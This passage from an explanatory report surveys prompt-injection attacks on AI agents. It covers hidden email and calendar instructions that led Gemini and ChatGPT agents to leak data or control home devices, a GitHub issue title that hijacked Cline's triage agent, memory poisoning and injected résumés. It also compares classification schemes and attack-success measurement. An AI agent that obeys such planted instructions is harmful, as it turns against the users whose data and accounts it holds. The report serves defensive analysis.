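*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. The request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

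### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Other attacks do more than steal data. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions into calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked Google's Gemini assistants ordinary questions about them. They demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. Some deleted calendar events or sent out the contents of emails, and others opened the windows or turned on the boiler in a user's home.

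In one attack, the assistant started a video call that streamed the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) explains that a calendar invitation contained instructions to wait until the user typed a common courtesy, such as "thanks", and then open a link to the call. Because an assistant can read an instruction at one point in a conversation and act on it later, a safeguard that examined only the latest message would have found nothing but the courtesy. The attack could work only if the user first asked about the calendar.

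Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their method, adapted from a car security standard, combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how easy the attack is, including the equipment, expertise and time it requires. The 73% therefore does not measure how often people attempt these attacks or succeed at them.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Before publication, Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injections. The researchers estimated that such measures would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with recorded demonstrations on its live products.

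### How a bug report led to an altered release

The best-documented attack with consequences for other people involved Cline, a coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort the bug reports, or "issues", that anyone could file on Cline's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could run shell commands, so an instruction in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's code.

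The agent had no permission to change Cline's program, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated process that published new versions each night. An attacker could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly process to load them and steal its publishing credentials. Once the attacker's code was running, the remaining steps were a conventional intrusion that did not depend on the model.

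The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen one active. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

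In its account, Cline confirms the flaw and the stolen credential but does not identify the message that began the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes a deleted issue that he recovered from a public archive. An unknown user had opened it 12 days before Khan went public, with a title copied from a test that Khan had left in a public repository. Bargury could not recover some of the attacker's files, so he inferred the path from this issue to the stolen credential. The timing and the copied title support his inference. He thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point.

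Sources disagree about how much harm this did. Cline calls the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody took users' data. A blog post that LWN quotes stresses that OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the computer and was installed without consent. Either way, the same credential would have let a less restrained attacker send malware to the same people. Cline has since removed the AI agent from this work, stopped its publishing processes from using the shared cache and replaced its long-lived credentials.

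### Software errors and poisoned memory

Sometimes the error occurs in the surrounding software before the model receives any input, as it did with OpenClaw's group chats. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of recorded flaws, includes one in the coding tool Windsurf, which added file names to the user's prompt. An attacker could write an instruction as a file name, and the model would receive it as part of the user's request.

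The same list includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems. An attacker could use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue. A user called joaxcar reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that pays people for finding flaws, and GitLab released fixed versions in February 2025. GitLab rated it 6.4 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attack was complex and required a user to take some action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. The technical reports are restricted, so outsiders know which capability the attack abused but not how the text reached the model.

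In July 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine of these tasks, including one that reads the user's Gmail, and each starts when the user clicks a button. The other extension could forge the click because Claude for Chrome never checked whether a person had made it, so the flaw hardly involved the model. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran without approval. Manifold had reported the flaw on 21 May, and The Hacker News (2026) found it still unfixed on 14 July.

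Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection. It seems closer to a confused deputy attack, because the attacker chooses when a prompt runs but not what it says. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats it as one of four July attacks with the same underlying flaw. All four exploit an agent's access to private accounts, but they need different remedies. In this case, a check on the click would have stopped the attack, while a model that identified every speaker perfectly would still have run the task.

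When an attack poisons an agent's memory, that memory becomes the entry point for another attack. In MemGhost, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, a single email makes an agent write the attacker's instructions into a file it consults in later sessions, so deleting the email does not end the attack. Nobody has reported a real victim, but the method succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, according to Forkast.

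### Job applicants, advertisers and a cloud provider

Many people who use prompt injection outside research are not criminals in the usual sense. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, found real résumés on the site with sentences telling an AI to rate the applicant highly. Applicants had hidden these sentences from recruiters in tiny white type. This attack matters even if the screening model has no tools, because its score can affect who gets an interview.

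Akdemir and Levy found these résumés while Indeed was considering language models for matching applicants to jobs, so the résumés do not show that anyone gained from the trick. To test whether it could work, they wrote ten similar passages and inserted them into résumés from 1,564 applicant-job pairings. They tried each passage on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompts and defences, for a total of 1,200 experiments. A passage succeeded if it made the model less likely to report that a résumé lacked evidence for one of the employer's criteria.

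Without extra protection, the reasoning model o4-mini resisted every passage. GPT-4.1-mini did so only with explicit warnings and a defence designed for the task. But the passages were fixed in advance, and a determined applicant could keep rewriting a passage until it worked.

Companies use a similar trick to promote their products. Microsoft (2026) examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, some of which open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the text arrives as if the user had written it. The prompt requests a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count does not show how often these attempts changed an assistant's later recommendations.

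In early December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning unusual error messages. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages contained text asking any AI agent using the tool to send back the computer's login name and public internet address, along with the agent's current task and instructions. The tool needed none of this information to handle the developer's requests.

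Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages, described them as a defence against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied, so the attack is known to have completed only the first link. The messages came from the tool's legitimate operator over a connection with a valid security certificate, so checking that a tool result comes from the right company does not ensure that its instructions are safe.

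### How common real attacks are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of prompt injections on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 sites, partly because a site's operator can add the same text to thousands of pages.

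Targeted searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
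| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted only the model's system prompt. Many of the other injections came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their material, so counting all injections greatly overstates the number of criminal attacks. Most of the disruptive injections were requests for nonsense such as random numbers, but 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as commands to delete files or database tables.

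Few of these injections would work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing them. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved more of the page's structure. A model that is only summarising a page can also do little harm, so these trials measure whether models follow injected instructions more than the damage that follows.

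In April 2026 Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, which combined a phrase search with classification by Gemini and human review. The scan found mostly pranks, attempts at self-promotion and efforts to deter AI systems. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could come from a small number of pages.

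Both scans would miss the attacks that have worked best in demonstrations. They searched for familiar phrases, but the EchoLeak email was worded as a normal business request to avoid detection. They also covered only public web pages, not private email, calendars or internal documents. The low counts are therefore good evidence that crude theft attempts are rare on the public web, but weak evidence about attacks aimed at a particular person or company.

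Evidence about criminals' use of prompt injection comes mainly from security companies. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. In October, Barracuda found phishing emails that targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Zscaler and Barracuda sell protection against threats like these. Their findings are good evidence that criminals have started trying prompt injection, but they do not establish how often it succeeds.

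## Ways of classifying the failure

Investigators, testers and programmers classify prompt injection differently because they need to know different things about it. Published schemes sort cases by where the injected text entered, how the attacker wrote it, which part of the system is weak, or what damage may follow. The same incident can therefore correctly have a different label in each scheme.

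### Where the text entered

The most common division is between direct and indirect injection. In a direct injection the attacker writes to the model, and in an indirect one the attacker leaves text where the model will find it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use this division in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

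The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves. Direct and indirect injection both appear under availability (the system stops working properly), integrity (it does the wrong thing) and privacy (it gives up information). Only direct injection also appears under misuse. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's authors, describes misuse as producing output that could harm other people, for instance by getting round a model's defences. An email that makes an assistant send fraudulent messages to the user's contacts therefore has no obvious category. The harm resembles misuse, but the injection is indirect, so the case would have to go under integrity.

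The US non-profit MITRE uses a similar division in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS lists three forms of *LLM Prompt Injection*. In the *Direct* form, the attacker is a user of the model. In the *Indirect* form, the prompts arrive through a separate data channel, such as a website or a database. In the *Triggered* form, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection.

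The third form overlaps with the second. The calendar attack on Google's Gemini was indirect because its instructions came from an invitation, and triggered because they took effect only after the user typed "thanks". A record of the attack could use both labels, since one describes the route and the other the timing.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft examined are harder to classify, because "direct" and "indirect" each describe both who wrote the text and which channel carried it. A company writes the prompt, but it reaches the assistant as the user's own message. The direct form does not fit because the company is not a user of the assistant, and the indirect form does not fit because the text does not come through a separate data channel. The user's click might make it a triggered injection.

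The division is also coarse. A tool description and a tool output both count as indirect, although models can treat them very differently.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, adds supply-chain injection as a third route. This covers text that an attacker plants in a model's training data or in a document collection the model searches. Other schemes would call an attack through searched documents indirect. EchoLeak is an example of such an attack, because Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while searching for material to answer a question. Adding up "indirect" attacks across several studies therefore requires checking how each study classifies retrieved documents.

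### How the attacker wrote it

In the 2023 HackAPrompt competition, members of the public tried to make language models print a set phrase despite a developer's prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues, who organised it, collected more than 600,000 attempts and described 29 techniques in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. A simple instruction, for example, states the attacker's request outright, while context ignoring tells the model to disregard what came before. Obfuscation disguises words that a filter might catch, and payload splitting breaks the request into pieces for the model to join.

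Testers can use a list like this to try each technique on their own product. But the list can never be complete, because attackers can always invent or combine wordings. *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a poster from the security company CrowdStrike, names more than 185 techniques. HackAPrompt's participants also typed their attacks directly into the prompt, so its taxonomy doesn't cover what an attacker gains by putting the same words in an email or a tool description.

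Wang and colleagues instead classify attacks by how the attacker produces the text. They sorted the 37 attack papers in their survey as follows:

| Method | Type | Papers | How the attacker produces the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual template | Heuristic | 16 | A person writes it, often making it sound recent or authoritative |
| Generation by a model | Heuristic | 3 | Another language model writes it, following set rules |
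| Structural encoding | Heuristic | 4 | The attacker puts it in an unusual form, such as a picture made of characters |
| Gradient search | Optimisation | 6 | A program uses the model's internal calculations to find tokens that make obedience more likely |
| Genetic or sampling search | Optimisation | 8 | A program tries many variations and keeps those that work |

These categories indicate what the attacker needs. For example, gradient search generally requires access to the model's weights, while a manual template requires only a way to deliver text. The survey also uses the categories to show that researchers still test defences mainly against handwritten templates, even though automated search accounts for 14 of the 37 papers.

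The scheme is less useful for explaining why a model obeyed. A person and a program could write the same sentence, and an investigator who has only the sentence may be unable to tell which wrote it. Structural encoding also fits the scheme poorly, since it describes the form of the text, which a program could produce as easily as a person.

Wang and colleagues classify defences by the stage at which they act. Text-level defences deal with the model's input, model-level defences change how the model processes that input, and execution-level defences restrict what the model can do. These stages roughly match the first three links in the chain of harm, which are entry, adoption and the use of a power.

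### What in the system is weak

A programmer needs a name for the weakness behind an attack in order to repair it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), another MITRE catalogue, lists kinds of flaw in software and hardware. *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from external data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". This weakness is a subtype of command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command. The entry uses "prompt injection" to mean an attack that may exploit this weakness or others.

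In one of MITRE's examples, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and inserts whatever identifiers the user supplies into the prompt. An attacker adds an extra request after the second identifier, and the chatbot carries it out. MITRE fixes this by accepting only text in the format of an identifier. This works because a valid input is a short code, but nobody could write a similar rule for emails.

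CWE-1427 is worded as a fault in how the product constructs the prompt. That description fits OpenClaw, which gave a stranger's group-chat messages the user role, and the coding tool Windsurf, which added file names to the user's prompt. It fits the inbox example less well, because the software correctly labels the stranger's email as tool output and the model obeys it anyway. The definition also mentions only users and developers, but the stranger is neither, and the attack works against the user, among others.

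MITRE's guidance on indirect injection is inconsistent. In the entry's extended description, MITRE warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may be malicious. But in the notes for people who classify flaws, it advises that a different CWE might apply when a prompt comes from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Two analysts could therefore follow the entry carefully and disagree about whether it covers EchoLeak.

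In the same notes, MITRE suggests another category when the main problem is that sensitive information was included by accident. Yet in its second example, a developer puts a secret token in the system message and the chatbot reveals it when a user asks. That looks more like an accidentally included secret than confusion about sources.

More usefully, CWE allows "chains", in which one weakness leads to another. MITRE lists a real case in a library that uses a language model to write database queries. Prompt injection altered the code the library used to draw charts, and a second weakness let that code run. Recording both weaknesses shows that a programmer could break the chain at either one.

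### What damage may follow

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August. It puts prompt injection first, as the two earlier editions did. Five of its entries matter most here:

| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | What it covers |
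|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Private data reaches a channel that nobody authorised |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Wrong but believable output influences a person or a program |
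| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

OWASP's definition of prompt injection has widened. In an earlier edition, *LLM01* defined it as an attacker manipulating the model into carrying out the attacker's intentions. According to Respan, a company that sells testing tools for agents, the 2026 definition covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input can be an image, a sound recording, a saved memory or the model's own intermediate reasoning.

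This definition does not require an attacker, so it covers the documentation chatbot that replied as a gerbil. It does not clearly require an instruction either, so it might cover a false claim that a model repeats from a web page, which would also fall under the separate entry for misinformation. Such a wide definition is less likely to miss a case, but it makes the category of little use for identifying what went wrong.

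The 2026 ranking is the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Hundreds of practitioners also voted, as they had for earlier editions. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted a large gap between the votes and the incident data to move an entry up or down, but they did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' judgement.

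Prompt injection shows how much this weighting matters. It would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

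That explanation is plausible, but the counts are not enough to test it. They would also be low if criminals rarely used prompt injection successfully, which would fit the few serious attempts researchers have found on public web pages. Companies presumably work hard to prevent data leaks too, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident record. The sorting could also have lowered the count for prompt injection, because if the classifiers gave each incident a single label, an injection that ended in a leak might have counted only as a leak.

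First place therefore reflects practitioners' judgement of the risk more than the frequency of recorded incidents. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the top in recorded incidents, but voters put it near the bottom, and it rose only two places, to seventh.

### Three cases under every scheme

The table below applies each scheme's wording to the inbox example, EchoLeak and the attack on Cline. These are interpretations, not official classifications. The ATLAS row also uses MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, a separate technique in which an attacker's prompt makes a model reveal private information.

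| Scheme | Inbox example | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect injection; privacy | Indirect injection; privacy | Indirect injection; integrity and privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect; data leakage | Indirect; data leakage | Indirect, perhaps also triggered |
| HackAPrompt | Simple instruction | Simple instruction, worded as business email | Simple instruction |
| Wang and colleagues | Manual template; indirect | Manual template; indirect or supply-chain | Manual template; indirect |
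| CWE-1427 | Doubtful, because the software labelled the email correctly | Doubtful, because the text came from a third party | Fits if the software put the issue's title into the agent's instructions |
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt injection; information disclosure; excessive agency | Prompt injection; information disclosure; improper output handling | Prompt injection; excessive agency |

Every scheme classifies all three as prompt injections, and most classify them as indirect. The indirect label is least certain for Cline, because anyone could file an issue for the agent to sort, which put the attacker in much the same position as a user. Under OWASP's definition, as Respan describes it, an injection is direct when it comes from "someone with the user's access path", which might describe whoever filed the issue.

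OWASP's entries overlap, which is useful because each label that fits an incident points to a different repair. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email was the injection, the confidential details that left the company were the disclosure, and the employee's software mishandled the output by loading an image from an address that Copilot had written. In the inbox example, excessive agency applies because an assistant that only had to summarise email could also send it.

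The HackAPrompt row hardly distinguishes the cases, since the attacks differed mainly in where the text was and what the model could do. None of the schemes records how much harm followed. EchoLeak has no known victims, whereas real users downloaded the altered version of Cline.

Accidents such as the gerbil reply also fall outside ATLAS, which describes what an "adversary" does, and the NIST taxonomy, which covers only attacks. CWE-1427 and OWASP's 2026 definition can include them because neither requires an attacker.

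### Whether jailbreaks belong

OWASP has changed how it classifies jailbreaking. Its earlier entry used the term as another name for direct injection. By 2025, as Real Python notes, OWASP called it a form of prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety rules entirely. The 2026 edition classifies it as a subset of direct injection.

Other sources treat jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them different techniques, and Wang and colleagues left papers on jailbreaking out of their survey. MITRE's ATLAS has a separate entry, *LLM Jailbreak*, which includes jailbreaks where an attacker alters the model's weights. These may involve no hostile prompt, so not every jailbreak is a prompt injection.

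Treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as one category is practical for testers, because the same wording tricks can work for both. The argument for separating them is that they need different fixes, since a model that never mistook a third party's instructions for its user's could still give the user a recipe for napalm.

One way to tell jailbreaks from injections is to ask whether the model should carry out the request for anyone. If it should refuse everyone, as with the recipe, compliance is a jailbreak. If it should comply for the user but not for a stranger, as with forwarding the doctor's letter, complying with the stranger is an injection. The control condition in Edelman and colleagues' experiments relies on the same comparison.

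Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. A web page might contain a planted instruction to write malicious software, along with a story designed to overcome the model's refusal. The imitation reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested also fits both categories, since it was meant to elicit harmful answers by imitating a more trusted role. The record of such an attack should include both labels.

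### Documents the user asked the model to follow

Schemes based on entry point would treat every malicious instruction in a README as indirect, even though the user wanted the agent to follow the file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks "context-dependent", meaning that the user authorises the agent to decide what to do based on what it finds, such as a configuration file. They argue that research has largely overlooked these tasks. A defence that ignores all outside text therefore looks better on most existing benchmarks than it would in real use.

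Whether such a case counts as instruction-channel exploitation depends on how much authority the user delegated. A request to install a program doesn't authorize the model to upload private files, so obeying a README instruction to upload them counts as exploitation.

Suppose instead that the README names a package to install, and the package is malicious. The user asked the agent to install packages, and the agent has followed an authorised channel. Either the user was wrong to trust the project or the project was wrong to trust a contributor, so this is an ordinary software supply-chain attack. A careful agent might still notice the danger, but better separation of instruction channels would not help the agent do so.

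An attacker can exploit a conditional request without giving an instruction. If a user tells an assistant to book a room once a supplier confirms a visit, the attacker could email a false confirmation. The email supplies only false evidence, so it too falls outside the definition.

The published wording does not handle these distinctions well. OWASP's definition depends on what the developer intended, although here the user sets the limits. MITRE's note on CWE-1427 refers to sources that a product should not have trusted, but a product may be right to trust a README on how to install a program and not on what to do with private files.

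### Mistaken identity and knowing obedience

CWE-1427 describes a model that fails to distinguish its sources, which implies that the model obeys the wrong source because it misidentifies where an instruction came from. ATLAS and OWASP describe only what the model does, so their definitions also cover a model that identifies the source correctly and obeys anyway.

The main argument for grouping the two errors into one class is practical. An investigator usually cannot tell which one occurred, and in the inbox example, a mail tool that blocked messages to unknown addresses would prevent the harm from either.

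The main argument for two classes is that a developer retraining a model needs to know which error to correct. Training a model to recognise speakers would do little if it already recognises them. Russinovich's steering experiments suggest that models differ in this respect. Kariyappa and Suh's three failure stages offer a finer division, but identifying them requires access to the model's written reasoning.

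It seems best to put all incidents in one class and record the mechanism separately when there is evidence for it. If analysts had to choose between the two errors, they would mostly be guessing.

### Questions for recording a new incident

The six questions below are drawn from the published schemes and the disputes about where their categories divide. They are not an existing standard. The last column applies them to the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which do not fit well under either the direct or the indirect label.

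| Question | Main basis | Answer for the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text, and which channel and role label carried it? | NIST, ATLAS | A company wrote it; a link put it in the user's message |
| What had the user or developer authorised that source to request? | The dispute over delegated authority | A summary of the page, but no lasting change to recommendations |
| How did the text present itself, and did its author mean to redirect the model? | HackAPrompt, Wang and colleagues | As the user's own request; yes, for promotion |
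| What did the model do, and which permission did it use? | OWASP | Unknown; the prompts tried to use its ability to save memories |
| What changed outside the model, and for whom? | NIST, OWASP | Unknown |
| What evidence shows why the model obeyed? | CWE-1427, research on role confusion | None |

The first question covers the author, the channel and the role label separately because they can differ, as they do here. The third allows for accidents. The fourth and fifth separate a successful injection from any harm it caused, so a demonstration such as EchoLeak would not count as a theft.

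A record that also uses OWASP's codes should give the edition, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) in 2026. Every question must allow "unknown" as an answer, since a public record can omit something as basic as the entry point, as GitLab's does.

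## How success rates are measured and why they disagree

The same model can get very different results in different tests. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in one of Anthropic's browser tests, but role spoofing by Edelman and colleagues succeeded against it every time in their own test environment. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it depends on the attacker's goal, what the attacker could write and how many tries the attacker had.

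### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many tests follow the design of AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several of the experiments described so far. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each test has four steps:

1. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill.
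2. While working on it, the agent calls a tool whose output contains the attacker's text. The researchers place this text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email.
3. The text asks for an injected task, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
4. When the agent stops, one program checks whether it completed the user task and another checks whether it completed the injected task.

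The programs check what changed in the simulated accounts, such as whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

They paired every user task with every injected task in the same setting. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injected ones, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. This gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 cases, which produce three scores:

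- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent completes the injected task.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two scores. An assistant that refused to summarise any inbox containing a suspicious email would never forward the doctor's letter, but it would also fail every user who had received such an email. An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. For most of the models in the 2024 study, the share of user tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

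A model can also look secure because it is incompetent. The more capable models in that study tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo also runs the injected tasks on their own as user tasks to show which ones an agent can do at all. Edelman and colleagues' control condition has a similar purpose.

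### What moves the score

Success rates depend heavily on the injected task. On GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time. One travel task never succeeded because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which counts as a failed attack. Attacks also rarely succeeded when the request was plainly sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. The overall score is an average over all cases, of which 38% come from the office setting and 17% from Slack, so a different mixture would give a different score for the same model.

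Success rates also depend on the attacker's text. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four phrasings of the same request and found large differences between them. Choosing the best phrasing for each case raised the success rate by about another ten points. Text near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. They also varied whether the attacker knew the names of the model and the user. An attack that used the correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and one that said only "the model" and "the user" succeeded in 45.8%. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. Testers who give the attacker the right names therefore assume knowledge that a stranger might not have.

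The channel is another influence, even when the text is identical, as Syed and Yasaei's comparison of user messages and tools showed.

Tests also define success differently. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an assistant forwarded the doctor's letter and mentioned this in its summary, AgentDojo would record a successful attack, but the competition would not. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, reports in *Your AI agent can be compromised* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is about 3.2% of attempts, but the rate is a poor measure of how secure the models were because it includes every failed attempt by people who were still looking for an attack that worked. More persistent participants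 could have lowered the rate while finding more attacks.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts (n = 100) has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

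Real attempts are not independent, and the difference can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The last column applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt:

| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
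| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the rest, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. More generally, when p varies between scenarios and attempts within each scenario are independent, applying the formula to the average p gives an upper limit on the overall success rate. Attempts can also be so similar that whatever stopped one stops the next.

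An attacker who improves after each failure can exceed that limit. The realistic number of attempts also depends on the situation. A stranger who writes to one person may have only a few chances before someone notices, but one with an account on the same product can practise there first.

A test can also record no successful attacks even when the true success rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so rates up to about 3/n remain compatible with a score of zero. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode. This setting in Claude Code replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 trials were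 independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, and if each scenario counts as a single trial, the limit is about 4%.

Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for Auto Mode and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His attack gave the model no instruction, so it falls outside instruction-channel exploitation and does not contradict the 0.00% result. A user who took the 0.00% as a measure of the product's overall safety would still have been wrong.

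### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses attack texts written in advance. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and lets researchers compare two models on identical input. But a model can pass it by recognising familiar wording, the weakness Ye and colleagues describe.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive attack" in two senses. Some mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, and others mean that the attacker repeatedly queries the target and revises the text after each result. A test can include either without the other, so two "adaptive" success rates may not measure the same thing.

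Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off sections of the input with delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. With these defences, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1%, while that of adaptive attacks was above 95% for both. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

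Separate detectors did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate material. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against simple attacks.

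They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted if any one participant broke it, so the participants' result again reflects the effect of repeated attempts, with the added advantage that people try different things.

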